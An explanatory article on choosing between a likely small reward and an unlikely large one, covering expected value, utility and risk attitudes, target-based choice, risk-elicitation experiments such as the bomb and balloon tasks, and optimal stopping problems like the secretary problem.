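# A likely small reward or an unlikely large one: how to choose when there is only one attempt

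## Chance, payoff and target: what is being compared

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain, a gamble is a list of possible results with a probability for each. A common problem asks the chooser to pick between a good chance of a modest reward and a poor chance of a large one, with only one attempt. For example, a job-seeker with time to prepare for only one interview may have to pick between a post they would probably get and a much better one they probably wouldn't. The better choice depends on the probabilities and the sizes of the rewards, and also on what the chooser wants, so two sensible people can rightly choose differently between the same two gambles.

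For example, a person with one attempt might have to choose between option A, an 80% chance of $40, and option B, a 25% chance of $160. If the attempt fails, they get nothing. The *payoff* is the amount they receive if they succeed, and the *success probability* is the chance of receiving it. The example assumes that they know both probabilities exactly. This is a strong assumption, as Autor (2016) points out in *Uncertainty, Risk Preference, and Expected Utility Theory*, though probably a reasonable one in some important settings. It fits dice and casino games well, but job interviews much less so.

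### Expected value and the break-even rule

The *expected value* of a gamble is found by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. For option A it is 0.80 × $40 + 0.20 × $0 = $32. For option B it is 0.25 × $160 + 0.75 × $0 = $40, which is $8 more. Over a very long run of plays, A brings in about $32 a play and B about $40, but a single play of A pays either $40 or nothing.

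A short piece of algebra turns this into a rule that needs no adding up. Write p and x for the probability and payoff of the safer option, and q and y for those of the long shot. The long shot has the higher expected value when q × y is greater than p × x. Dividing both sides by q × x gives

y / x > p / q

The payoff ratio is how many times as large the big prize is as the small one. The inverse ratio of the probabilities is how many times as likely the safer option is to pay out. Under the *break-even rule*, the larger prize has the higher expected value exactly when the first ratio exceeds the second. In the example, B's prize is 4 times as large as A's and A is 3.2 times as likely to pay out, so B has the higher expected value.

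The rule also shows how much room for error there is. With everything else fixed, the two options would be equal if B's prize fell from $160 to $128 (3.2 × $40), or if the chance of winning it fell from 25% to 20%. A chooser who suspects that 25% is optimistic can therefore ask whether the true chance is below 20%, which is often easier than estimating the chance itself.

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how many times larger the long shot's prize must be for it to have the higher expected value. The gap between the probabilities is badly misleading when the long shot is very unlikely. Drops from 80% to 25% and from 60% to 5% are both 55 percentage points, but the safer option is 3.2 times as likely to succeed in the first case and 12 times as likely in the second. In the second case, a long shot against a $40 prize would have to pay more than $480 to have the higher expected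 value.

The rule applies only when failure pays nothing in both options. Suppose that failing at B cost the chooser $20. Its expected value would be 0.25 × $160 minus 0.75 × $20, which is $25, and option A would now have the higher expected value even though neither ratio has changed. If failure in either option costs or pays something, the chooser has to calculate the expected values in full.

### Utility and attitudes to risk

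Expected value counts every dollar equally, but most people don't, at least when the sums are large for them. To someone with an empty fridge, the first $40 matters more than the next $40. Decision theorists handle this with *utility*, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, which doesn't have to rise in proportion to money. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, with utilities in place of dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that theorists today usually treat utility as a measure of preference, so it can cover anything a person cares about, including other people's welfare.

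Suppose the chooser's utility is the square root of the payoff in dollars. Then $40 has a utility of 6.32 and $160 a utility of 12.65, so four times the money is worth only twice as much. Option A has an expected utility of 0.80 × 6.32, or 5.06, and option B has 0.25 × 12.65, or 3.16, so the chooser should take A.

Squaring these numbers turns them back into dollars. This chooser would swap option A for a certain $25.60 and option B for a certain $10. Economists call such a sum the gamble's certainty equivalent, and it gives a simple way to define three attitudes to risk. A *risk-neutral* person values a gamble at its expected value, which is $40 for option B. A *risk-averse* person values it below that, as the square-root chooser does. A *risk-seeking* person values it above that. Autor uses the square of money as an example of risk-seeking utility, and someone with that utility would value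 option B at a certain $80.

Being risk-averse does not by itself settle the choice in favour of A. The amount of aversion matters, and a convenient way to vary it is to let utility equal money raised to some power r. An exponent below 1 means risk aversion, exactly 1 means risk neutrality and above 1 means risk seeking, as Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, set out. The two options are equally good when

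0.80 × 40^r = 0.25 × 160^r

Dividing through gives 4^r = 3.2, so r is about 0.84. A chooser should take A if their exponent is lower than this and B if it is higher. Someone with an exponent of 0.9 is risk-averse but should still take B, which is worth about $34 to them. That is less than its expected value of $40 but more than the roughly $31 that A is worth to them.

By the same algebra, someone with a utility of this kind should prefer B only if the payoff ratio raised to the power r exceeds the probability ratio. For the square-root chooser, the payoff ratio must exceed 3.2 squared, about 10.2, so B's prize would have to be more than about $410.

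Few people know their own exponent, but they don't need to. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so we can give winning nothing a utility of 0 and winning $160 a utility of 1. Option B then has an expected utility of 0.25 for everyone, and the choice depends only on the utility of $40. Option A is better if that utility is above 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.3125.

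Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, describe the utility of an outcome on such a scale as the probability that would make a person indifferent between having the outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best result with that probability and the worst result otherwise. The chooser can therefore ask how good a chance of $160 it would take to give up a certain $40. Anyone whose answer is more than about 31% should take option A.

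### Needing a fixed amount

Sometimes the chooser has a *target*, an amount or result that they need, where falling short counts as failure and any excess is worth nothing. Someone stranded without the $30 fare home should take option A, which gives them an 80% chance of getting home, against 25% for B. Someone who needs $100 should take option B, because even a 25% chance is better than option A, which can't pay that much.

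For any target up to $40, the smaller payoff, A has the better chance. If the target is above $40 and up to $160, only B can reach it. Expected value doesn't affect the choice. If B's prize were $1,000, the traveller who needs $30 should still choose A. If the prize were only $101, the person who needs $100 should still choose B, although B's expected value would then be about $25, against $32 for A.

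Maximising the chance of reaching a target is a special case of maximising expected utility. The utility function has a single step, with every amount below the target given a utility of 0 and every amount at or above it a utility of 1. The expected utility of a gamble is then 1 times the probability of reaching the target plus 0 times the probability of missing it, which equals the probability of reaching the target.

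On the scale that runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for $160, the choosers compare like this:

| Chooser | Utility of $40 | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (money squared) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 | B |
| Risk-neutral (money itself) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| Mildly risk-averse (power 0.9) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 | B |
| More risk-averse (square root) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | A |
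| Needs $30 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | A |
| Needs $100 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | B |

A person with a target has no fixed attitude to risk. Someone who needs $100 should turn down a certain $99 for a 25% chance of $160, which looks reckless to anyone who doesn't know about the target. Someone who needs $30 should prefer a certain $30 to either gamble. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility*, find more generally that a target near the bottom of what a gamble can pay goes with risk-averse behaviour, and one near the top with risk-seeking behaviour. They also warn that a manager rewarded for hitting a fixed number has reason to maximise the chance of hitting it, which often leads to choices that are not the best for the company. In the example, a risk-neutral company would want option B, but a manager with a $30 target would pick option A.

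Real needs are rarely all-or-nothing. The traveller would still be glad of spare cash, and a chooser can care both about money and about reaching a particular amount. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, show that this mixture is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that has a jump. Suppose the traveller values money dollar for dollar and puts an extra value of k dollars on having at least $30. Option A is then worth 32 + 0.80k and option B is worth 40 + 0.25k. A is better when k is more than about $14.55, so a fairly modest extra value on getting home is enough to reverse the ranking by expected value.

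The other complication is that people often don't know how much they will need. Suppose a repair bill is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $160. A payoff of $40 covers it a quarter of the time, and $160 always does. The chance of being able to pay is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, with option A and 25% with option B, which matches the risk-neutral row of the table. If small bills are more likely, so that $40 is enough half the time, the chances are 40% and 25%, which match the square-root chooser's values.

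Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that any expected utility can be read as the probability of doing at least as well as an uncertain benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to cases where the chooser has to judge the probabilities personally. On this reading, risk-averse people are those who think a low benchmark is most likely. The equivalence holds only if the benchmark is independent of the gamble, which is not always the case. For example, two investments may earn the same return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low, and only the second may meet the investor's needs.

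### Only one attempt

A *single-shot choice* is made once, with no later attempts over which luck could average out. Someone who will face options A and B every day for a year is not making a single-shot choice, even on the first morning. Over 365 plays, option B brings in about $14,600 on average and option A about $11,680, and the good and bad days largely cancel. Someone who plays only once and takes option B has a 75% chance of getting nothing. Choices of a career, a spouse or a place to live are closer to single-shot choices, since people make them a few times at most.

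The number of attempts can reverse the right choice even when the gambles stay the same. Suppose the person who needs $100 can play the same option four times and keep all the winnings. Option A now reaches the target if at least three of the four plays succeed, which happens 82% of the time. Option B needs only one success, which happens 68% of the time. With one attempt, the chances were 0% for A and 25% for B. Repetition also gives expected value its clearest justification. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes maximising it as the best long-run policy for repeated play, while its use as a guide to one attempt is more open to dispute.

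A chooser with one attempt can aim for the highest expected value, the highest expected utility or the best chance of reaching a target. In the example, option B has the highest expected value. Which option has the highest expected utility depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. Option A gives the best chance of reaching a target below $40, and option B gives the best chance if the target is above $40.

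## Naming your own prize before one roll of a die

Options A and B had fixed prizes, but often the chooser sets the prize and therefore the chance of getting it, as when someone picks an asking price for a used car. In a dice game with the same trade-off, the player names a whole number t from 1 to 20 and then rolls a 20-sided die once. If the roll is t or more, they win t dollars; otherwise they get nothing. Naming 1 guarantees $1, and naming 20 gives a 5% chance of $20.

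The player wins on 21 − t of the 20 faces, so the success probability is (21 − t)/20 and the expected value is t(21 − t)/20.

| Number named | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1.00 |
| 4 | 85% | $3.40 |
| 7 | 70% | $4.90 |
| 9 | 60% | $5.40 |
| 10 | 55% | $5.50 |
| 11 | 50% | $5.50 |
| 12 | 45% | $5.40 |
| 14 | 35% | $4.90 |
| 17 | 20% | $3.40 |
| 20 | 5% | $1.00 |

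A risk-neutral player should name 10 or 11, which both average $5.50. Raising the number from t to t + 1 gains the player a dollar on each of the 20 − t faces above t, but loses t dollars on face t, which no longer wins. The raise therefore increases the average only if 20 − t is greater than t, so only while t is below 10. At 10, the player gains a dollar on each of ten faces and loses $10 on one, so the average stays the same. The break-even rule gives the same answer, since $11 is 1.1 times $10 and the 55% chance of winning $10 is 1.1 times the 50% chance of winning $11.

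A small mistake in choosing the number lowers the expected value only slightly, since every number from 8 to 13 has an expected value of at least $5.20. The numbers t and 21 − t always have the same expected value. For example, 7 and 14 both average $4.90, although 7 wins twice as often.

### When to stop raising the prize

Counting faces works for a fair die, but the same reasoning covers any case in which a bigger prize is harder to get. Write S(x) for the chance of getting at least x. Naming x then has an expected value of x × S(x). At the best x a tiny change in either direction makes no difference, which in calculus terms means

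S(x) + x × S′(x) = 0

Here S′(x) is the rate at which the chance changes as the prize goes up, and it is negative. Rearranging gives

x × (−S′(x)) / S(x) = 1

The left-hand side is the percentage by which the success probability falls when the prize rises by 1%. The player should therefore keep raising the prize while this fall is less than 1%, and stop when it is exactly 1%.

These are percentages of the current chance, not percentage points. Suppose the player could name amounts in cents, with a chance of (21 − x)/20 of winning x dollars. Raising a $5 prize by 1%, or 5 cents, lowers the chance from 80% to 79.75%, a loss of about 0.3%, so the raise is well worth making. Raising a $15 prize by 1% lowers the chance from 30% to 29.25%, a loss of 2.5%, so $15 is too much. At $10.50, a 1% raise lowers the chance by 1%.

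The best prize to name depends on how the chance of winning falls as the prize grows. On the die, the chance falls by the same amount with each extra dollar, and the best prize wins about half the time. If the chance instead starts at 100% and halves with every extra $7, the best prize is about $10.10 and wins 37% of the time. If the chance falls slowly enough, a risk-neutral player should name the largest prize on offer. For example, suppose the chance of getting at least x dollars is 1 divided by the square root of x. Raising the prize by 1% then lowers the chance by only about 0.5% of its current value, however large the prize already is, so the expected value keeps rising. A 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10, while a 1% chance of $10,000 has an expected value of $100.

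A seller who names one take-it-or-leave-it price has the same problem. The price is the prize, and the chance of winning is the chance that the buyer values the item at that price or more. A seller who thinks that 80% of buyers would pay $40 and 25% would pay $160 is choosing between options A and B. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes for *CS269I*, a computer science course on incentives, call the best price the monopoly price. If the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the monopoly price is 1/2 and the seller earns 1/4 on average. According to the notes, no truthful auction, one in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, can earn the seller more from a single bidder.

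According to lecture slides by Shah, an equivalent stopping condition is that the best price equals the chance of a sale divided by the density of buyers at that price, which is how concentrated their valuations are around it. A seller who relies on this condition can miss the best price when expected value has more than one peak. Suppose nine buyers in ten would pay up to $20 and the tenth would pay up to $500. A price of $20 always sells, and $21 has an expected value of only $2.10, so a seller who tries small increases will conclude that $20 is best. But a price of $500 has an expected value of $50. Shah's slides define a class of "regular" distributions, including the uniform and the bell curve, for which there is only one peak.

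Sellers also differ from the dice player in that they keep the item if nobody buys it. If the item is worth $4 to the seller and a buyer's limit is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 20, the gain from a sale is the price minus $4, and the best price rises to $12 or $13. Having something to fall back on is a reason to aim higher, and this also applies to a dice player with more rolls to come.

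### Risk attitudes and fixed needs

The stopping rule needs only a small change for a player whose utility is money raised to the power r. For this player, 1% more money is worth about r% more utility, so they should stop when a 1% rise in the prize costs r% of the success probability. Suppose the chance falls evenly from 100% for a prize of nothing to zero at some maximum M. A 1% rise then costs x/(M − x) percent of the chance, and setting this equal to r gives

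x / M = r / (1 + r)

The best prize is half the maximum for a risk-neutral player, a third of it for someone with square-root utility and two-thirds of it for someone whose utility is the square of money. If utility is money raised to the power r, the chance of winning the best prize is 1/(1 + r).

On the 20-sided die, M is 21, the lowest number that can never win. A player with square-root utility does best with t = 7, which has a 70% chance of winning and is worth as much to them as a certain $3.43, compared with $3.02 for naming 10. A player with squared utility does best with t = 14, which has a 35% chance and is worth $8.28 to them, compared with $7.78 for naming 11. Each gives up 60 cents of expected value and is right to do so. Although 10 and 11 have the same expected value, 10 is better for anyone slightly risk-averse and 11 for anyone slightly risk-seeking.

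A player who needs $15 should name 15 and accept a 30% chance. Naming 14 would win more often but never pay enough, and naming 16 would cut the chance to 25% for a dollar they don't need. An onlooker who didn't know about the $15 and assumed a power utility would infer an exponent between about 2.2 and 2.8, which implies strong risk-seeking. If the same player needed $4, they would name 4, and the inferred exponent would be between 0.20 and 0.27, which implies strong risk aversion. The number a player names is therefore weak evidence of their attitude to risk unless the onlooker also knows how much the player needs.

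### When the player doesn't know how much they need

Suppose now that the player needs some amount but will learn how much only after the roll, and that it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. Naming t meets the need only if the roll is at least t and the need is at most t. The chance of both is

(21 − t)/20 × t/20

The chance of having enough is the expected value divided by 20. A player who wants to maximize that chance and one who wants the highest average payoff should therefore both name 10 or 11, which gives a 27.5% chance. The result is the same if the amount needed is a rival's roll of a separate 20-sided die and the player hopes to win at least that many dollars.

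This is the simplest case of a result by Castagnoli and Li Calzi, who showed that any expected utility is also the chance of doing at least as well as an uncertain benchmark. Other utilities correspond to other beliefs about how much the player needs. The square-root player acts as if there were a 50% chance that $5 will be enough, since the square root of 5/20 is one half. For the squared-utility player that chance is only about 6%, so this player goes for a bigger prize.

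The benchmark's meaning is less clear when the person has no particular need in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be a minimum that the person knows only roughly, what someone in their position could fairly expect, or what they would get by staying out of the gamble. In the last case, a risk-averse person is a pessimist about the alternatives. Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that they find none of these readings completely convincing.

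We can't tell from people's choices whether they think in utilities or in targets. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that maximising the chance of meeting an uncertain target satisfies the same axioms of rational choice that Leonard Savage set out in 1954 as a foundation for expected utility. They conclude that the choice between the two languages is a matter of convenience, but they see a practical advantage in targets, because people then need to judge only probabilities. This seems right for the dice game, where most players could at least try to estimate how likely $7 is to be enough, but few could say what their exponent is.

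The equivalence depends on the need being independent of the roll. Suppose the rival receives whatever the player's own die shows, instead of rolling a separate die. If the roll is below t, the player gets nothing, and if it is above t, the player gets t but the rival gets more. The player keeps up only when the roll is exactly t, which has a 5% chance whatever number they name. Their expected value still varies from $1 to $5.50 depending on that number, but a higher expected value doesn't make them more likely to keep up.

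Abbas and Matheson start with a utility function and look for a single fixed target that would give the same result. They measure utility from 0 to 1, so a gamble's expected utility can be treated as a probability. The gamble's *aspiration equivalent* is the amount it has that probability of exceeding. In their example, a risk-averse person faces a payoff between $0 and $200, most likely near $100. The expected utility is about 0.90, and the payoff has a 90% chance of exceeding roughly $45, so the aspiration equivalent is about $45. The certainty equivalent is higher, at about $76.

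They propose solving the problem with managers' fixed targets by having the company set each project's target at its aspiration equivalent under the company's utility. A manager who then picks the project most likely to meet its target also picks the one with the highest expected utility for the company. The target changes when the prospects do. In their example, a manager has an 85% chance of reaching $3 million in revenue and then finds a much better option. Keeping the company's attitude to risk the same raises the target to $4.1 million, which the manager has a 95% chance of meeting. This works only if the company and the manager agree on the probabilities, and a manager who wants an easy target has a reason to understate the chances of good results.

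Suppose a player with power utility names no prize and instead receives an amount drawn evenly from 0 to M. Their expected utility is 1/(1 + r), which is also the chance that the draw exceeds r/(1 + r) of M. The draw's aspiration equivalent is therefore r/(1 + r) of M, which is also the prize this player should name under the r/(1 + r) rule. The two amounts generally differ for other utility functions.

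### A hundred boxes and one bomb

If the best number depends on r, an experimenter can estimate r from the number a person chooses. Crosetto and Filippin (2013) did this in *The "bomb" risk elicitation task*, using 100 boxes on a screen, one of which hid a bomb. Participants decided how many boxes, k, to collect. Each box was worth 10 euro cents, but anyone who collected the bomb got nothing. The chance of avoiding it is (100 − k)/100, so this is the dice game with 100 sides. A risk-neutral player should collect 50 boxes, for an average of €2.50, and a player with power utility should collect 100 × r/(1 + r).

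In the main version, the computer collected one box a second until the participant pressed a stop button. The experimenters drew the bomb's position only at the end, so it never interrupted anyone's choice. They ran the study in Jena, Germany, in 2012 with 1,559 participants, mostly students, and gave different groups different versions. The 269 who played the main version collected 46.5 boxes on average, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.85. Half of them stopped between 36 and 55 boxes. Crosetto and Filippin classed 52.1% as risk-averse, 14.7% as risk-neutral and 33.2% as risk-seeking.

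On average, then, these participants were close to risk-neutral for sums of a few euros. The individual figures are less reliable. Someone who collected 40 boxes gave up only 10 cents of expected value compared with someone who collected 50, but their implied exponent is 0.67 instead of 1. With so little money at stake, a careless choice can easily be mistaken for an attitude to risk. Fifty is also the obvious middle number, and some of those classed as risk-neutral may have picked it without calculating anything.

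This instability appeared when people repeated the task. Sixty-one people played five times without being told in advance that they would repeat it, and were paid for one round picked at random. Their average rose from 44.2 boxes in the first round to 50.8 in the fifth. Only 18 of them kept all five choices within ten boxes of each other, and 19 went up and down by more than ten boxes from round to round. For people whose choices vary this much, a single choice is weak evidence of what they will choose next.

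With power utility, the best fraction of boxes to collect depends only on the exponent r, so doubling the value of every box should leave the choice unchanged. But when Crosetto and Filippin doubled the value to 20 cents, participants became significantly more cautious, and the median choice was 40 boxes. Choices also varied with money already won. Among 93 people who had just played a different game for money, those who had won nothing collected about 47 boxes on average. The average fell to about 40 for winnings of around €2.70, then rose again for larger winnings. No single r describes people who behave like this, even if it describes one choice at one level of stakes.

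The experimenters compared the higher-stakes version with three other common ways of measuring risk attitudes, giving each to a separate group of nearly 90 people. The median exponent was 0.67 with the boxes and 0.75 in an investment game, where participants decided how much of a sum to stake on a coin-flip. It was about 0.33 for people who chose one of five coin-flip lotteries, and 0.32 for people who made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The groups rated their own willingness to take risks about equally. On the 20-sided die, a player with an exponent of 0.75 should name 9 and one with an exponent of 0.32 should name 5, so the advice would depend on which test the player had taken.

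Many people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning the same sum, so a test that offers a certain amount can make a gamble feel like a possible loss. Collecting boxes avoids this problem because it offers no certain amount above zero. As a check, the experimenters put €2.50 on the desks of 135 participants and described the game as staking that money. The average barely changed, at 46.3 boxes.

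### Pumping up a balloon

Psychologists more often use a balloon task, which Lejuez and colleagues introduced in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). Each pump of a balloon on a screen adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. The player can collect the money at any time but loses it if the balloon bursts first. According to De Groot's *Burst Beliefs* (2020), the original version had 90 balloons in three colours. Blue balloons were equally likely to burst on any pump from the 1st to the 128th, yellow ones on any pump up to the 32nd, and orange ones on any pump up to the 8th. For a blue balloon, the plan with the highest expected value is therefore 64 pumps, which wins $3.20 half the time. The 64th pump adds less than a tenth of a cent to the expected value, and the 65th takes about as much away.

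Participants stopped much earlier than that. *Variations on the balloon analogue risk task* (Young and McCoy, 2018) reports the original study's averages, and the last column here shows the result of applying the r/(1 + r) rule to them.

| Balloon | Last possible burst | Best number of pumps | Average pumps | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Yellow | 32 | 16 | 11 | 0.52 |
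| Blue | 128 | 64 | 28 | 0.28 |

People seemed most timid with the balloons that were least likely to burst. If a fixed attitude to risk explained the early stopping, the implied exponent would be the same for all three colours. At 28 pumps a blue balloon has an expected value of about $1.09, compared with $1.60 at 64 pumps, so the average player gave up almost a third of the available money.

Part of the explanation is that the experimenters didn't tell participants how the bursts worked. Most people had to guess from experience, and it takes many balloons to learn the odds over a range of 128 pumps. De Groot points out that players therefore choose under unknown odds on the early balloons, and that some learn the odds faster than others. The score therefore reflects both attitude to risk and ability to learn.

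The scoring can also bias the results downward. When a balloon bursts, nobody knows how far the player meant to go, so the usual score averages only the balloons that survived. Suppose someone plans 30 pumps for half the blue balloons and 90 for the other half, an average of 60. About 77% of the balloons planned for 30 pumps survive but only 30% of those planned for 90, so the average over the survivors is about 47. Researchers still use this score, as in *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, a 2026 study in which players again didn't know when the balloons would burst.

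Tiredness and impatience do not fully explain why players cash in too early. Young and McCoy had 114 psychology students play 250 balloons each. Some players' balloons inflated by themselves, and those players still cashed in too early. In another experiment, every balloon took the same amount of time, so cashing in early did not let players finish sooner, but they still did it. Players who saw balloons burst were initially more cautious than those who learned the outcome only at the end of each trial, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

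In one variant of the balloon task, players state the number of pumps in advance, as they name a prize in the dice game. Pleskac and colleagues (2008), whose results De Groot reports, used this variant, showed players every burst point afterwards, and told them the range and that 64 was best. Women then averaged 57.7 pumps and men 63.7. Two later studies left out the advice about 64 and still found averages of 61.9 and 58.5. Most of the apparent risk aversion in the original task therefore seems to come from how the task works and what players know about it, and fairly little from a dislike of risk. De Groot advises against telling players the best number, because someone who answers 64 may just be following instructions. Some players, often with a scientific background, work out 64 for themselves, so their answers reflect arithmetic more than their attitude to risk.

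The balloon score may still be a useful predictor, even if it doesn't measure r. In the original study it correlated with sensation seeking, impulsivity and self-reported behaviour that was risky for health and safety. It helped to account for that behaviour even after controlling for demographics and questionnaire answers.

De Groot's other objection applies to the boxes as well as the balloon. Below the halfway point, each extra pump or box raises both the risk and the expected value, so a player who goes from 30 pumps to 50 may like risk more or may just want more money. To separate these motives, an experimenter has to vary the risk while holding the expected value constant. The 20-sided die makes this easy, because a player could choose between naming 7 and naming 14, which both pay $4.90 on average. Someone who picks 14 either likes risk or needs more than $7.

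## Three rolls of a die, keeping the last

Suppose a player may roll a six-sided die up to three times. After the first or second roll, they can stop and collect that number in dollars, or give it up and roll again. If they roll a third time, they must keep the result. Unlike a player who names a prize before a single roll, they can try again after a low roll, so they have to decide when to stop.

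The way to find the rule with the highest average payoff is to start at the last roll and work backwards, a method called backward induction. The third roll is worth $3.50 on average. A player on the second roll should therefore keep a 4, 5 or 6 and give up anything lower. They keep the roll half the time, for an average of $5, and otherwise go on to a roll worth $3.50, so having two rolls left is worth

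0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $3.50 = $4.25

On the first roll, a 4 is now too low to keep, because the two remaining rolls are worth $4.25 on average. The player should stop only on a 5 or 6, which happens a third of the time and pays $5.50 on average. The game is worth a third of $5.50 plus two-thirds of $4.25, or about $4.67.

More rolls make it worth holding out for longer. The mathematician Theodore Hill solves the five-roll game in *Knowing When to Stop* (American Scientist, 2009). The player should stop only on a 5 or 6 in the first three rolls, and on a 4 or higher in the fourth. With six rolls, the player should stop on the first roll only if it is a 6. Ferguson, in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (1989), traces the method back at least to 1875, when the mathematician Arthur Cayley used it on a lottery in which a person may keep drawing tickets but receives only the value of the last one.

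### The same game with a target

A player who needs at least $5 should stop on a 5 or 6 and roll again on anything else. They miss only if all three rolls are 4 or lower, so they succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or 70.4%. A player who needs $6 should stop only on a 6, and succeeds with probability 1 − (5/6)³, or 42.1%. Neither player's stopping threshold changes with the number of rolls left.

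| Rule | Average payoff | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average: stop on 5+ at the first roll, 4+ at the second | $4.67 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| At least 5: stop on 5+ at either roll | $4.61 | 70.4% | 35.2% |
| A 6: stop only on 6 | $4.26 | 53.7% | 42.1% |

Each rule is the best of the three for its own aim. The first two rules differ only when the player rerolls the first roll and then rolls a 4, which happens in one game out of nine. Rolling again replaces a certain $4 with an average of $3.50, but gives a one-in-three chance of reaching $5. Over all games, the player who needs $5 therefore gives up an average of about 6 cents a game for an extra 3.7 percentage points of success.

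The player who needs $6 gives up more money on average. If their first roll is a 5, they should trade a certain $5 for two more rolls that pay $3.92 on average, because this gives them a 30.6% chance of a 6. Rerolling anything below a 6 would be a poor rule for somebody who needs only $5, since it cuts their chance of success to 53.7%.

Suppose a player values money dollar for dollar but, like the traveller who needed the fare home, puts an extra value of k dollars on reaching a target, here at least 5. With a 4 on the second roll, stopping is worth $4 and rolling again is worth $3.50 plus a third of k, so the player should roll again if k is more than $1.50. If the extra value is instead for a 6 and is between $3 and $9, the player should compromise by turning down a 5 on the first roll but accepting one on the second. This gives a 39.8% chance of a 6 and an average payoff of $4.47.

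Attitudes to risk matter less in this game than in the game of naming a prize. To a player with square-root utility, the last roll is worth as much as a certain $3.26, and the last two rolls $4.07. For a player whose utility is the square of money, the figures are $3.89 and $4.52. Despite their quite different attitudes to risk, both players should stop on 5 or 6 at the first roll and on 4 or more at the second, like a risk-neutral player, because a die shows only whole numbers and their values fall between the same ones. A target of 5 or 6 does change the rule.

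### Choosing one candidate from many

An employer who interviews candidates one at a time has a similar problem if they must accept or reject each one on the spot. Mathematicians call the standard version the secretary problem. Ferguson lists its assumptions: there is one job, the employer knows the number of candidates, n, and the candidates come in random order. The employer can rank those seen so far, without ties, but has no other information about how good they are. The employer can't go back to a rejected candidate, and counts hiring anyone but the best as a failure.

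The best rule is to pass over a certain number of candidates and then take the next one who is better than everyone before. Let r be the first position at which the employer is willing to accept someone. The best candidate is in position j with probability 1/n. The employer gets as far as position j only if the best of the earlier j − 1 candidates was among the r − 1 they passed over, which has a probability of (r − 1)/(j − 1). The chance of success is therefore

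(1/n) × the sum, for j from r to n, of (r − 1)/(j − 1)

When n is large and the employer passes over a fraction x of the candidates, the chance of success is close to −x ln x. This chance is highest, at about 37%, when x is 1/e, which is also about 37% (e is the constant 2.718...). With 100 candidates, the employer should pass over 37.

But few employers would regard the second-best of 100 candidates as a complete failure. Bearden (2006), in *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, kept most of the assumptions but changed the aim to the highest average quality. Each candidate's quality is a number drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. The employer still learns only whether each candidate is the best so far, and must accept the last one if they have rejected all the others. If c is the first position at which the employer will accept someone, the average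 quality of the person they hire is

1 − (c − 1)/(2n) − 1/(2c)

The two subtracted terms are the losses from waiting too long and from not waiting long enough. The more candidates the employer passes over, the more likely it is that the best has already gone and that they will end up with the last candidate, who is no better than average. If they pass over too few, the best of those may be easy to beat, and the first person to do so may not be very good. Increasing c by one adds 1/(2n) to the first loss and takes about 1/(2c²) off the second. These changes balance when c² = n, so the employer should pass over about √n candidates, or more exactly √n − 1.

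With 100 candidates, passing over the first nine leads to hires with an average quality of 0.905, while passing over 37 lowers the average to 0.802. The gap between the two rules widens as the number of candidates grows. With 10,000 candidates, an employer who wants only the best should pass over about 3,679, while one who wants the highest average quality should pass over 99.

Under the square-root rule, an employer with 100 candidates passes over the first nine instead of the first 37. In a letter to *American Scientist*, Stephan (2009) calculated that this lowers the chance of getting the best candidate from 37% to about 22%. But it raises the average rank of the person chosen from 81 to 91, on a scale where the best candidate ranks 100, and lowers the chance of being left with the last candidate from 37% to 9%.

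An employer who would be happy with either of the two best candidates should pass over some candidates at first, then for a while accept only someone who is the best so far, and after that also accept someone who is second-best so far. According to American Scientist, the chance of success is more than 57%, even with a million candidates.

### When the assumptions fail

The square-root rule depends on quality being spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it suits jobs that many candidates would do well. If nearly all the value lay in one candidate, say one worth a thousand times as much as all the others put together, the average quality of the person hired would depend almost entirely on the chance of getting that candidate. The employer should then pass over about the first 37% of candidates, whether the aim is to hire the best one or to get the highest average quality.

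An employer who can measure quality directly should use a different rule. In a version that Ferguson attributes to Moser (1956), the employer sees each candidate's number and knows that the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Backward induction works as it does with the die. The last candidate averages 0.5, so the employer should accept the second-last if that candidate is above 0.5. This gives an average of 0.625 with two candidates left, so the employer should accept the third-last if that candidate is above 0.625, and so on. With 100 candidates, the person hired averages about 0.98, compared with 0.905 when the employer learns only whether each candidate is the best so far.

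The two aims still call for different rules when the chooser knows how quality is distributed, even if it isn't spread evenly. According to *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025), a chooser who knows the distribution can guarantee about a 58% chance of getting the best or, with a different rule, an average of at least about 74.5% of what always choosing the best would give. These guarantees disappear if the chooser is wrong about the distribution. The 37% rule doesn't use the distribution, so its guarantee still holds. The paper also proves that no rule for getting the best can achieve both the full 58% when the chooser's beliefs are right and the full 37% when they are badly wrong.

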